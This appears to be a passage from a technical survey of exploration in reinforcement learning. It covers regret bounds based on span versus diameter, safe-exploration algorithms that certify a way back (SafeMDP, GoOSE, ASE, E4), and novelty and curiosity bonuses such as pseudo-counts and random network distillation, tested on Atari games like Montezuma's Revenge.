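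Zhang and Ji's theorem contradicts an earlier claim by Bartlett and Tewari, who sketched a proof that some MDPs with one-way diameter d force a regret of order d × √(SAT). The span is at most d, so Zhang and Ji's bound is at most of order √(d × SAT), which is smaller. The mistake appears to be in the sketch, which adds up the agent's losses over roughly d² × T steps of testing, although the run lasts only T steps.

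Zhang and Ji's algorithm, EBF, needs H and has no efficient implementation. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, claim to remove both limitations with PMEVI-DT. Like EBF, it estimates differences in bias. During planning, it uses these estimates to adjust the values after each round and to limit how far an optimistic transition can raise an action's value above the value estimated from the observed frequencies.

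The claim holds, with conditions. PMEVI-DT runs in polynomial time and doesn't require H as input, but it does require the run length, T, and assumes that the span is at most T^(1/5). Any fixed span satisfies this assumption once T is large enough, but for a span of 500, T must be about 3 × 10¹³ steps. The bound also has a second term that grows like T^(9/20), only slightly slower than √T, and has much larger factors of S and A.

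Boone and Zhang tested the new planning method on a five-state version of RiverSwim. Without prior information, it performed almost exactly like ordinary extended value iteration. They explain that most of the regret arises early, before the agent has any useful information about the bias. When they gave the algorithm correct information about the bias in a three-state version, its early regret fell sharply.

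### What not knowing the span costs

Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, reach the same rate with a simpler algorithm, FOCUS. It caps the values as SCAL does, adds a bonus that depends on the observed variance, and solves a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/T. If the agent knows the span, its regret is of order

√(span × SAT) + span × S²A

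up to logarithmic factors. Without that knowledge, FOCUS uses a cap of √(T/(S³A)), and the second term becomes span² × S³A. After a billion steps in a two-state, two-action MDP, this cap is about 7,900, whereas T^(1/5) is only 63.

The table applies these results to Home and Pit with *e* = 0.001, where the span is 500, and omits constants and logarithms. The last column shows how long the run must be before the guarantee reaches the optimal order, √(span × SAT).

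| Algorithm | Source | Needs H | Efficient | Factor multiplying √T | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGAL.C | Bartlett and Tewari | yes | no | 1,414 | never |
| SCAL | Fruit and colleagues | yes | yes | 1,414 | never |
| EBF | Zhang and Ji | yes | no | 45 | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| PMEVI-DT | Boone and Zhang | no | yes | 45 | 10⁴⁵ |
| FOCUS, span known | Zamir and colleagues | yes | yes | 45 | 8,000 |
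| FOCUS, span unknown | Zamir and colleagues | no | yes | 45 | 4,000,000 |

The difference between the last two rows is partly unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues prove that no algorithm without prior knowledge can have both the optimal leading term and a second term that grows more slowly than the square of the span. Their simplest example uses the two versions of the Attic, which differ in whether the agent can stay.

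An agent that doesn't know which version it is in must find the Attic, because otherwise it might lose 0.5 per step forever. This takes 1/*e* searches on average, and the agent loses 0.5 on each. If the agent then can't stay there, it has lost about 0.5/*e* in an environment whose span is only 0.5. An agent that knew the span was 0.5 could have ruled out the other version without searching. The proof sets 1/*e* to a large enough multiple of √T that no agent can meet the desired bound in both versions.

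This penalty arises because the learner has to travel to the states it wants to sample. With a simulator, which lets the learner try any action in any state, *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) achieves the best span-based rate without knowing the span. For the simple method of estimating a model and planning in it directly, without discounting, however, *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) proves a bound that still contains the diameter.

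For an agent that learns on one unbroken path in a weakly communicating MDP, the best worst-case regret is now known to be of order √(span × SAT), up to logarithmic factors, and an efficient algorithm can achieve it with or without knowing the span. The remaining open questions are mostly about how the smaller terms depend on the number of states. Zamir and colleagues conjecture that the second term can shrink by a factor of S when the agent knows the span, but they expect this to be hard to prove.

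### Why near-traps remain expensive

In the Attic example at *e* = 0.001, the factor in front of √T is about 63 in the best diameter-based bound and 2 in the best span-based bound. In Home and Pit, the factors are about 63 and 45, respectively. The span there is half the diameter and grows just as fast as *e* shrinks.

The span is small when a state is hard to reach but makes little difference to the agent's reward, or when a state is hard to leave but gives nearly as much reward as the rest of the environment. It remains large when a state is both bad and hard to leave, the combination that makes a near-trap dangerous.

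A better analysis couldn't remove this loss, because a learner without other information has to make at least one trip into Pit and lose the reward. Zamir and colleagues also prove a more general lower bound. For any algorithm, including one that knows the span, there is an MDP of diameter at most D in which the expected regret is at least T/4 for every run length T up to DSA/32. With two states, two actions and a D of one billion, the bound covers the first 125 million steps.

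Knowing H can help an agent avoid wasteful exploration, but giving an algorithm a small, correct H also means that someone has already checked the environment for near-traps, or at least assumed it has none.

With *e* = 0 the span-based theorems no longer apply, and the proof for FOCUS shows where they need a way back. The proof first bounds the γ-regret, which compares each reward with (1 − γ)V*(s_t) and so hardly registers a fall into a trap. To get from there to ordinary regret, Zamir and colleagues use the inequality

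regret ≤ γ-regret + (1 − γ) × T × (largest difference in discounted value between states)

In a weakly communicating MDP, this difference in discounted value is at most twice the bias span for any discount factor. With γ = 1 − 1/T, the last term is therefore at most twice the span for a run of any length. In Home and Pit with *e* = 0, the difference is 0.5/(1 − γ), so the last term equals 0.5 × T.

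## Exploring only where a way back is guaranteed (2012 to 2026)

None of the algorithms described so far keeps the agent out of Pit unless someone tells it in advance that the risky action is worth little. Another line of research lets the agent go somewhere new only if it can show beforehand that it can return, instead of assuming that it can recover from its mistakes.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) argue in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that the communicating assumption, which they call ergodicity, is impractical for most physical systems because these "would break before any reasonable exploration has taken place". For example, a robot helicopter learning to fly can't recover on its own after a crash. Their agent uses a belief, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in, to judge whether it could get home from the places it might explore.

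### Recalling the agent at a random moment

Suppose the agent leaves its home state under some exploration policy, and on each step an operator recalls it with probability 1 − γ. It then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a single return policy for which

P(the agent reaches home after the recall) ≥ δ

This probability covers the agent's uncertainty about the MDP, the random transitions and the moment of recall. (In earlier sections δ was the probability that a guarantee fails. Here it is the probability that the agent gets home.)

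Suppose an agent in Home and Pit, with γ = 0.99, assigns probability 0.9 to *e* = 0.01 and 0.1 to *e* = 0. If it takes the risky action immediately, it gets home with probability 0.901, so this policy is 0.9-safe but not 0.95-safe. If it first acts safely for 100 steps, that probability rises to 0.964, because the operator will probably recall it before it takes the risky action.

Under this definition, the agent only has to return eventually, so a Pit with *e* = 10⁻⁹ is as safe as one with *e* = 0.5. The definition does not exclude near-traps. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version that requires the agent to return within a fixed number of steps.

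They also explain why three simpler definitions don't work. One forbids dangerous states and actions and allows all others. This fails because safety depends on the whole policy. An action that breaks the robot 1% of the time is fairly safe if the agent takes it once but almost certainly fatal if it takes it a thousand times.

The definition requires one return policy that works across the whole belief, because a way back can exist in every MDP the agent considers possible without the agent knowing which route to take. In their example, the agent knows that exactly one of two routes home works, but not which one.

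The third idea is to average the possible MDPs and check whether the agent can return in the averaged MDP. In the Home and Pit example, the averaged Pit has an exit probability of 0.009. An agent there would certainly get out eventually, so the risky action looks perfectly safe, even though there is a 10% chance that the real Pit has no exit.

### Why the exact constraint is hard to check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that working with δ-safe policies is NP-hard in general, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for many problems that have no known ones. Their proof starts from one of these problems, 3SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a list of clauses can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause has three entries, each a variable or its negation, and is true if at least one entry is true.

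The proof turns the formula into a journey from a state S to the home state D. For each clause, the agent must pass through one of three states, one for each entry, and it can move on from a state only if that entry is true. The agent believes every assignment is equally likely. If its policy is to go from D to S and wait there, it has some chance of getting home exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. Anyone who could quickly check this policy at any safety level could therefore also solve 3SAT.

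The theorem is worded as a question about whether any δ-safe policy exists, but in this construction one always does, because the agent can stay at D. The proof shows that checking a given policy is hard, which is enough to rule out an efficient exact method.

### Planning the return first

Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter constraint that they can compute. They replace the uncertain transition probabilities p with their averages p̄, and subtract a penalty for the uncertainty that this hides:

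penalty(s, a) = Σ over s' of E[ max(0, p̄(s'|s, a) − p(s'|s, a)) ]

Planning then takes two steps. The agent first looks for the best return policy. For every state s, this gives a value v(s), which is the probability of getting home under the average transitions minus the expected total of the penalties on the way. They prove that v(s) never exceeds the true probability of return. The agent then looks for the exploration policy with the highest expected total of rewards and exploration bonuses, subject to

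E[ Σ over t of γ^t × ( (1 − γ) × v(s_t) − γ × penalty(s_t, a_t) ) ] ≥ δ

where the sum runs over the states and actions of the exploration policy. The first term is the chance of getting home from wherever the recall finds the agent, and the second is the penalty for uncertain transitions on the way out. The first step is an ordinary planning problem, while the second is a constrained one that linear programming can solve. Any method that explores by adding bonuses fits into this scheme, including R-max.

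In the Home and Pit example, the penalty in Pit is 0.0018 per step. The agent expects to spend 111 steps there under the average transitions, so the penalties add up to 0.2 and v(Pit) is 0.8 instead of the true 0.9. The whole trip scores 0.802 instead of 0.901. The approximation doubles the estimated risk, so an agent with δ = 0.9 would refuse a trip that the exact definition allows. Moldovan and Abbeel noticed the same factor of two in their experiments.

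The agent makes a new plan after every step, and the algorithm treats the agent's current state as the new home. The safety level therefore applies to each plan, not to the whole run. An agent that accepted a 2% risk of no return 100 times would have only a 13% chance of avoiding that outcome every time.

### Exploring Mars with and without the constraint

In the first experiments, the agent explores a grid in which every square has a height from 1 to 5. It can go down any cliff but can't climb more than one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. An explorer based on R-max goes wherever it can reveal the largest number of unknown squares. In one example, its second move is safe, but its third traps it with much of the map still unexplored.

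The second experiment simulates a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20 m squares. The rover can go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but can't climb slopes steeper than 5 degrees, so it can drive into a crater and never get out. It starts with rough heights from satellite data and measures the terrain around it more accurately as it drives. Moldovan and Abbeel ran each version for 15,000 steps and recorded how much the entropy of the height map, a measure of the rover's uncertainty, had fallen.

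| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 |
| no constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 |

Even the most cautious of these rovers learned more than twice as much as the unconstrained one, which soon got stuck in a crater. Exploration bonuses reward the agent for reaching unknown ground, but they don't account for how much other ground it can no longer reach. In a communicating MDP this doesn't matter much, because the agent can always come back for the rest. On this map, the rover could learn almost nothing more after a single wrong move. A rover that checked for a way back using only the average transitions, at a level of 0.98, did as badly as the unconstrained one.

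These numbers come from a single map, so they don't show that 0.70 is a good safety level in general. In randomly generated grid worlds, however, the constraint also increased the share of squares the agent explored.

### Known moves and smooth safety values

Moldovan and Abbeel don't prove how much their agent will explore, and an agent that never left its starting state would also be safe. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, prove that their algorithm, SafeMDP, is safe and explores everything it safely can. They assume different prior knowledge. The agent knows where every action leads, and all actions are deterministic, but it doesn't know which states are safe. A state is safe if its safety value is above a threshold, and the agent can take noisy measurements of this value in the states it visits.

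The agent can use measurements in one place to estimate the safety value in another because it changes smoothly. If the value at one state is at least 1 above the threshold and can't change by more than 0.2 per metre, every state within five metres is safe, even if the agent has never visited it. The algorithm uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, to estimate how high and how low each value could be.

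The agent starts in a small set of states that it knows to be safe and between which it can move freely. It adds a new state to this set only if the state meets three conditions:

- its safety value is above the threshold, judging by measurements nearby;
- the agent can reach it in one step from the certified set; and
- the agent can get from it back to the certified set through states that are also safe.

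The agent then travels to the certified state it is most uncertain about, among those where another measurement might enlarge the set of certified states. With a probability chosen in advance, it never visits an unsafe state, and after a limited number of measurements it has certified every state that anyone could certify from the same start with measurements of a given accuracy.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a smaller piece of Martian terrain, 120 m by 70 m, with a hill that the rover can't climb and a crater that it can't leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. They then removed parts of the algorithm. A rover that respected the safety threshold but didn't check for a way back soon reached a state from which it had no safe path to its next target. A rover that checked for a way back but ignored the threshold treated the whole map as reachable, crossed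 the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Both conditions were therefore necessary here. The experiment used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. They were chosen to keep each iteration safe, but they don't guarantee safety over the whole run.

SafeMDP maps the entire safe region, even if the agent has no use for most of it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) addresses this with GoOSE, an add-on for algorithms that ignore safety. The agent goes where the algorithm suggests if that place is already certified as safe. Otherwise, it takes measurements at certified places that could show whether the suggested place is safe, until it can accept the suggestion or rule it out.

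GoOSE keeps one set of states that are certainly safe and a larger set of states that could still be safe. The unsafe algorithm may choose only from the larger set, which shrinks as the agent learns. It eventually makes the same choices as if it had known the safe region from the start. In 64 path-finding tasks on Martian terrain, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path.

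### Learning on a practice rope

Both of these algorithms require knowledge of where every action leads. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) drops this requirement and also allows random transitions. Its example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings.

Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), receives an analogy map. For any two state-action pairs, the map matches the possible next states of one with those of the other and gives an upper limit on how much their probabilities differ. This limit might be zero for the same step at the same position on the two ropes, so what the agent learns on the practice rope also holds on the real one.

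The agent also knows the rewards, and a negative reward marks a dangerous action. It starts with a safe set of state-action pairs within which it can move freely. It computes an optimistic policy, as MBIE does, and follows that policy once it has certified every action the policy might lead to. Until then, it takes certified actions that resemble those on a possible way back from the edge of the certified set.

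To certify an action, the agent has to know every state the action could lead to. Data alone can't rule out a very rare fall, so ASE also needs a lower bound τ on the probability of every possible transition. Its confidence interval for the action must then be narrower than about τ/2. With ten states, τ = 0.01 and a 5% chance of error, this takes about 800,000 tries of a perfectly analogous practice action. Much of this number is due to the type of interval, since 300 tries without a fall would be enough to rule out that one particular outcome with the same confidence.

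Roderick and colleagues call an algorithm Safe-PAC-MDP if, with high probability, it never takes a dangerous action and performs more than ε worse than the best safe policy on at most polynomially many steps. They point out that requiring only a high probability of safety on each step would be much weaker, because even a small risk per step leads to an accident over a long enough run. In their grid world, MBIE reached unsafe states 85 times on average and R-max 5,016 times, while their algorithm, ASE, never did.

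Unlike ordinary PAC-MDP bounds, the bound for ASE contains a travel time and can grow with its fifth power. The travel time is the number of steps within which the agent can get from any state in a communicating set to any other with a probability of at least one half. It enters the bound because ASE has to travel to a safe place to try a similar action and then return, while an ordinary learner tries an unknown action where it finds it.

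Roderick and colleagues assume that this travel time is polynomial in the number of states and actions, and say that only contrived examples violate the assumption. Their example, a random walk that moves left or right with equal probability, does not violate it, because the walk needs only about n² steps to cross a line of n states. A walk that drifts backwards does violate it, because it needs exponentially many steps. The processor queue of Anselmi and colleagues is far from contrived, and has travel times of around 10²³ steps for 20 states.

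### An escape policy with a cost budget

*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (Bossens and Bishop, 2021) adds an escape policy to E3. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the expected discounted total cost must stay within a budget. In known states, the E4 agent explores or exploits much as in E3, with a slightly reduced budget to allow for errors in its model. In unknown states it wanders, but at every step it calculates the cost of returning to the known states. When this cost would nearly use up the budget, the agent switches to the escape policy.

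The calculation assumes that every step in an unknown state has the highest possible cost, and that the transitions are the least favourable ones in an uncertainty set, a range of models that must contain the true one with high probability. With these assumptions, the agent finds a near-optimal policy within the budget in polynomial time, and with high probability its exploration also stays within the budget.

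E4 still relies on the communicating assumption, because Bossens and Bishop require a finite diameter. In practice, it needs more. Suppose γ = 0.99, the highest cost is 1 per step and the agent's cost budget in Pit is 10. Pit must then have an exit probability of at least 9% in every model in the uncertainty set. An agent that has never been in Pit can know this only if someone has told it or it has learned it from similar states. The budget also limits only the expected cost, so an unlucky run can exceed it.

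The table lists the knowledge each method needs before the agent can trust a way back.

| Method | Source | What the agent has to know | What the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-safe exploration | Moldovan and Abbeel | a belief over possible MDPs | each plan allows a return with probability δ |
| SafeMDP | Turchetta and colleagues | where every action leads, how smooth the safety values are, a safe starting set | safety throughout, and a complete map of what it can certify |
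| GoOSE | Turchetta and colleagues | the same as for SafeMDP | safety throughout, and the choices of an agent that knew the safe region |
| ASE | Roderick and colleagues | rewards, an analogy map, the smallest transition probability, a safe starting set | safety throughout, and few steps far below the best returnable policy |
| E4 | Bossens and Bishop | finite diameter, uncertainty sets that contain the truth | costs within the budget, and a near-optimal policy for that budget |

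### Which policy the agent should have to match

An agent that must always have a way back may never find the best policy, because this requirement rules out good irreversible choices along with bad ones. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 0.5 per step at Home, and a one-way door leads to a Garden where it would earn 1 per step. SafeMDP and ASE would never let the agent through the door, and neither would δ-safe exploration at any high safety level. Over a million steps, the agent would earn about 500,000 less by staying at Home than it would in the Garden.

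If the agent can't tell the Garden from the Pit, its refusal to go through the door is not the method's fault. The argument from Strehl and Littman's two-sided example applies, so no learner could choose correctly in both cases. But the agent would refuse even if it knew exactly what was behind the door.

Roderick and colleagues call a safe region with no safe way out a true safe island. Pit with *e* = 0 is one, because a reward of zero doesn't count as dangerous. Entering a true safe island wouldn't violate the PAC-MDP criterion. The problem is a false safe island, where a safe way out exists but the agent can't certify it from inside. The best safe policy would leave, but the agent has to stay, so it falls short of that policy on every step. To tell the two kinds of island apart, the agent would have to examine every way out of every island. Roderick and colleagues consider this too demanding,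 so they exclude both kinds.

They call the unrestricted optimum an "unfair benchmark", because the optimal policy may pass through unsafe states. Their agent has to match the best policy that uses only actions from which it could safely return, even if it does not yet know which actions those are. To meet this demanding standard, they have to assume that the analogies are good enough to certify every such action. SafeMDP's benchmark is the largest region that any learner with the same starting set and smoothness assumption could certify. I think this comparison is fairer, because an agent falls short of it only by failing to use the information it had.

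However, such a benchmark can become trivial. If the agent knows only that playing safe at Home is harmless, it matches the benchmark by doing that forever. If the designers of SafeMDP's rover assume that the terrain is much rougher than it is, the rover can explore everything it can certify as safe and still hardly move. A fair evaluation should therefore also report how much the restriction reduces reward relative to the unrestricted optimum, where this can be estimated.

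Within a certified set, the agent can reach every state from every other, so the communicating assumption holds there. The regret theorems of the previous sections then apply to an agent that uses only certified actions. For example, if the agent ran Zamir and colleagues' FOCUS algorithm inside a fixed certified set, their regret bound would hold against the best policy in that set, regardless of any traps outside it. An agent that knows too little to certify anything new has to stay where it started, unless it can ask a human for help or undo its mistakes from a backup.

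## Novelty bonuses and curiosity in deep reinforcement learning (2016 to 2026)

The algorithms in the previous sections mostly keep a separate record for every action in every state. That doesn't work when the state is an image, because an agent playing a video game may never see exactly the same screen twice. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to handle such inputs. To make these agents explore, researchers often give them a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching states they have rarely seen or predict badly. Like optimism, the bonus doesn't depend on whether the agent can return from those states. In most of the experiments below, the agent can always return because the game restarts.

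### Where the square root comes from

Alongside MBIE, Strehl and Littman analysed a simpler variant, MBIE-EB, which plans with the observed averages instead of a confidence region and adds a bonus:

Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s'|s, a) max over a' of Q(s', a') + β/√n(s, a)

Here r̂ is the observed average reward, p̂ is the observed transition frequencies, n(s, a) is the number of times action a has been tried in state s, and β is a constant. MBIE-EB is also PAC-MDP.

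To see why the bonus has this form, suppose the agent takes action a in state s and observes a reward r and a next state s'. The quantity r + γV*(s') is then a random sample whose mean is the true optimal value of the action. With rewards between 0 and 1, every sample lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the average of n samples falls below the mean by more than

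(1/(1 − γ)) × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at most δ. A bonus of this size makes up for bad luck in the samples, so the agent's estimate very probably stays at or above the true value. This is the optimism condition in the theorem of Strehl and colleagues. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, β comes to about 122, and it has to be larger still to cover all states and actions at once.

A bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of times an action has been tried, isn't enough for a PAC-MDP guarantee. After 10,000 tries, the uncertainty in the sample average is still about 1/100, while a bonus proportional to 1/n has dropped to about 1/10,000. An agent with unlucky early samples can then permanently abandon the best action. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that no algorithm whose bonus is at most β/n, for a constant β, can be PAC-MDP.

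### Counting screens that never repeat

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They train a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible screen. Let ρ be the probability of screen x before the model learns from it, and ρ' the probability immediately afterwards. The pseudo-count is

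N̂(x) = ρ(1 − ρ') / (ρ' − ρ)

If the model just records frequencies and has seen x in 4 of 100 observations, then ρ = 4/100, ρ' = 5/101 and the formula gives exactly 4. A model that recognises similarities between screens also gives a positive pseudo-count to a new screen that resembles old ones. The agent receives the bonus

β / √( N̂(x) + 0.01 )

When pseudo-counts equal real counts, the known guarantees still hold. With images, the optimism condition is the first to fail. A door that looks like many familiar ones gets a small bonus even if it leads somewhere new, so the agent may underestimate its value. Bellemare and colleagues also chose the bonus constant, β = 0.05, from a coarse search over settings rather than deriving it from a confidence bound.

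The pseudo-count can also stop growing. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) notes that the theory requires the density model to learn more and more slowly. If the model instead moves its probabilities a fixed fraction α of the way towards each screen it sees, the formula reduces to N̂ = ρ(1 − α)/α. With α = 0.01, a screen that makes up half of the agent's experience has a pseudo-count of about 50, whether the agent has seen it a thousand or a billion times.

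### Paying for surprise

Curiosity methods reward the agent for what it fails to predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, convert each screen s into a list of features φ(s). One network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and the bonus is its squared error:

(η/2) × ‖ predicted φ(s_{t+1}) − actual φ(s_{t+1}) ‖²

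where η sets the scale. They train the features on a second task, which is to work out from two successive screens which action the agent took. Features trained this way have no reason to include leaves moving in the wind, because leaves reveal nothing about the action. In a test with white noise over 40% of the image, the agent still reached its goal every time.

A curiosity bonus based on prediction error doesn't necessarily fall to zero as the agent gathers data. If an outcome is random and the features capture it, even a perfect model keeps making errors, so the bonus remains. A permanent bonus of 0.1 per step adds 10 to a state's discounted value at γ = 0.99. The agent's value estimates then stay above the return it can actually get, which violates the accuracy condition of the PAC-MDP theorem.

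The usual illustration is a television that shows random pictures. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, put one in a maze and gave the agent an action that changes the channel. The agent took far longer to learn to reach the goal, although in long runs it sometimes got there consistently. The television isn't a trap in the sense of this report, since the agent can walk away at any time but stays because the bonus has changed the reward.

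Count-based bonuses have a related weakness. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can either inspect something useful or keep running a display that shows varying labels. Over a long enough run, a pseudo-count bonus favours the display. With a bonus of one over the square root of the label's count, for example, one repeated label yields a total of about 2√T over T steps, while four equally frequent labels yield about 4√T, even if none of them gives the agent any information about the world.

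Random network distillation (RND) removes the randomness from the prediction task. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take a neural network f with random weights and never change it. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce its output on the screens the agent has seen. The bonus for screen x is

‖ f̂(x) − f(x) ‖²

The correct answer is a fixed function of the screen, so a perfect predictor would make no errors. The error tends to be large on unfamiliar screens because the second network has not been trained on them.

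Optimism is again missing here. Nothing ties the size of the prediction error to the uncertainty in an action's value, and a predictor that generalises well can reduce the bonus on screens the agent has never visited. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this fading signal as a serious drawback, along with the method's sensitivity to how the random network is set up. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to analyse how the bonus converges. The analysis assumes that the targets for different states are independent, which the paper acknowledges may not hold for similar states.

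*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that all these methods change the reward function of the original MDP. It argues that a bonus should therefore distinguish ignorance from randomness and fade to zero once the agent has learned its environment.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers judged these bonuses largely on one Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player moves through rooms full of deadly obstacles, and the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The first level has 24 rooms. An agent that presses buttons at random leaves the first room once every few million steps.

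Using pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to navigate 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points. In 2018, RND reached a higher average score after about 2 billion frames. The table gives the mean final scores Burda and colleagues report for RND, for the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and for a bonus based on errors in predicting the next screen's features.

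| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| Error in predicting the next screen | 400 | 33 | 1,712 | 0 |
| RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 | −3 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 | 6,464 |

The score of 400 was a result of the television problem. In these experiments the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action at random, so an agent near a doorway can't predict whether one more step will take it into the next room. The agent went back and forth between two rooms to collect the bonus.

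One longer RND run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) outperformed both RND and Pathak and colleagues' method on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore.

These scores don't show one irreversible mistake that RND didn't learn to avoid. The first level has four keys and six doors, and opening a door uses up a key. The last two doors stand in front of the room that completes the level, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut. Opening those easier doors brings immediate reward, and Burda and colleagues found that the agent rarely saved its keys. A wasted key can't be recovered within a game, but the agent could repeat the mistake thousands of times because each new game restored the keys.

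### What happens to the bonus after death

A designer has to decide whether the agent's intrinsic return, the discounted total of its future bonuses, ends when the game does. In episodic learning it does, so death has a value of zero. Burda and colleagues let the intrinsic return continue into the next game. They argue that otherwise the agent might become "overly risk averse". Their example is a player who attempts a difficult jump to reach a suspected secret room. If she fails, she has to replay the beginning, which is dull, but she can still look for the room.

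Suppose, for illustration, that the jump succeeds 10% of the time and the new room is worth 60 in future bonuses. Staying put is worth 10, and starting a new game is worth 8.

| How the agent values death | Value of jumping | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The bonus ends at game over | 0.1 × 60 = 6 | stay |
| The bonus continues in the next game | 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 8 = 13.2 | jump |

The second calculation is right for a simulator, where game over works like Fiechter's reset button and makes the game communicating. If death were permanent, the first calculation would be right and the caution it produces would be justified.

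When Burda and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone, the agents explored more rooms if their return continued past game over. With the game score added, these agents still found more rooms than agents whose return ended at game over, but average scores were about the same. Burda and colleagues kept the usual rule of ending the return at game over for the score itself, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, deliberately die and repeat this forever.

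Burda and colleagues made the same choice in the curiosity study, for a different reason. They wanted to see what agents do without external reward, and an end-of-game signal can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, an agent that earns 1 point for every step it stays alive will also get a high score. So they removed the signal, which made death "just another transition to the agent".

The agents avoided dying anyway, because death earned them almost no bonus. It sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as the agent hits them, and losing the last life replaces it with the familiar full wall. Agents with features trained like those of Pathak and colleagues collected more game reward than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, without seeing the score.

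This apparent self-preservation depends on which state follows death. A robot that drives into a ditch sees something it has never seen before and can't yet predict, rather than returning to a familiar starting point.

Home and Pit with *e* = 0 illustrates the difference when the bonus for arriving in a state is one over the square root of the number of visits. After 10,000 steps at Home, with γ = 0.99, the agent's future bonuses are worth about 1 if it stays there and about 16 if it goes to Pit and never comes back. An agent that maximizes only the bonus would choose Pit, even if it knew exactly where the risky action leads. An agent that also counts the reward of 0.5 per step at Home still chooses Pit if the bonus has more than about three times the weight of the reward.

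In a larger world, the agent would have a reason to avoid a trap, because the trap would soon run out of novelty while the rest of the map still had more to explore. But it would have to learn this first. The game-playing agents learned it by dying repeatedly, in training runs that for RND added up to about a year of continuous play. That method fails when an agent can die only once, because it can't act on what it learns from dying.

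Pathak and colleagues saw both effects in *Super Mario Bros*. Their agent learned to dodge and kill enemies without any reward for doing so, possibly because a killed agent sees only a small part of the game. It also got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through the first level. Jumping across takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that falls in gets no sign that anything lies beyond the pit. The agent still didn't learn to cross, even though restarts let it try again after every fall.

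### Dancing with skulls

Once the RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often began to interact with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*. They suggest this may be because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so remain rarer in the agent's experience than safe ones.

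The explanation fits how the bonus works. Agents gather little data near the skull, because careless ones soon die there and careful ones stay away, so the skull remains relatively unfamiliar and continues to produce a bonus. In one recorded game, the bonus rose sharply at several narrow escapes from enemies and when the agent lost a life.

That observation is qualitative, though, and the experiments measured scores and rooms visited rather than deaths. Roderick and colleagues counted visits to unsafe states in their grid world, but they did so for R-max and MBIE, the exact, tabular predecessors of the novelty bonus, so we can't infer from their counts how often a neural network with a pseudo-count or RND bonus would enter such states.

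### Bonuses without a restart

One remedy is to keep the bonus but limit the policies that may pursue it, much as Moldovan and Abbeel did with their return constraint. *ActSafe* (2024) lets the agent seek out whatever its model is most uncertain about, but only using policies in a safe set. Its analysis bounds the total uncertainty that any policy in the set could still encounter over T steps. The bound falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes, apart from terms that depend on how complicated the dynamics are. The guarantee covers only what the agent learns inside the set, and by design a region that no safe policy enters can stay unknown forever.

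In *NEORL*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues do without resets. They point out that resets save time and also keep the agent near its starting states, away from parts of the environment with poor rewards. In the real world, though, a reset often requires a person to step in. Their algorithm learns in one unbroken run and plans optimistically, as UCRL2 does, but it handles systems with continuous states, such as robot arms.

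The assumption of recoverability returns in their proof in another form. For every policy π that the agent may use, there has to be an energy function V, which grows with the distance from a central point, such that

expected V at the next step ≤ c × V now + K

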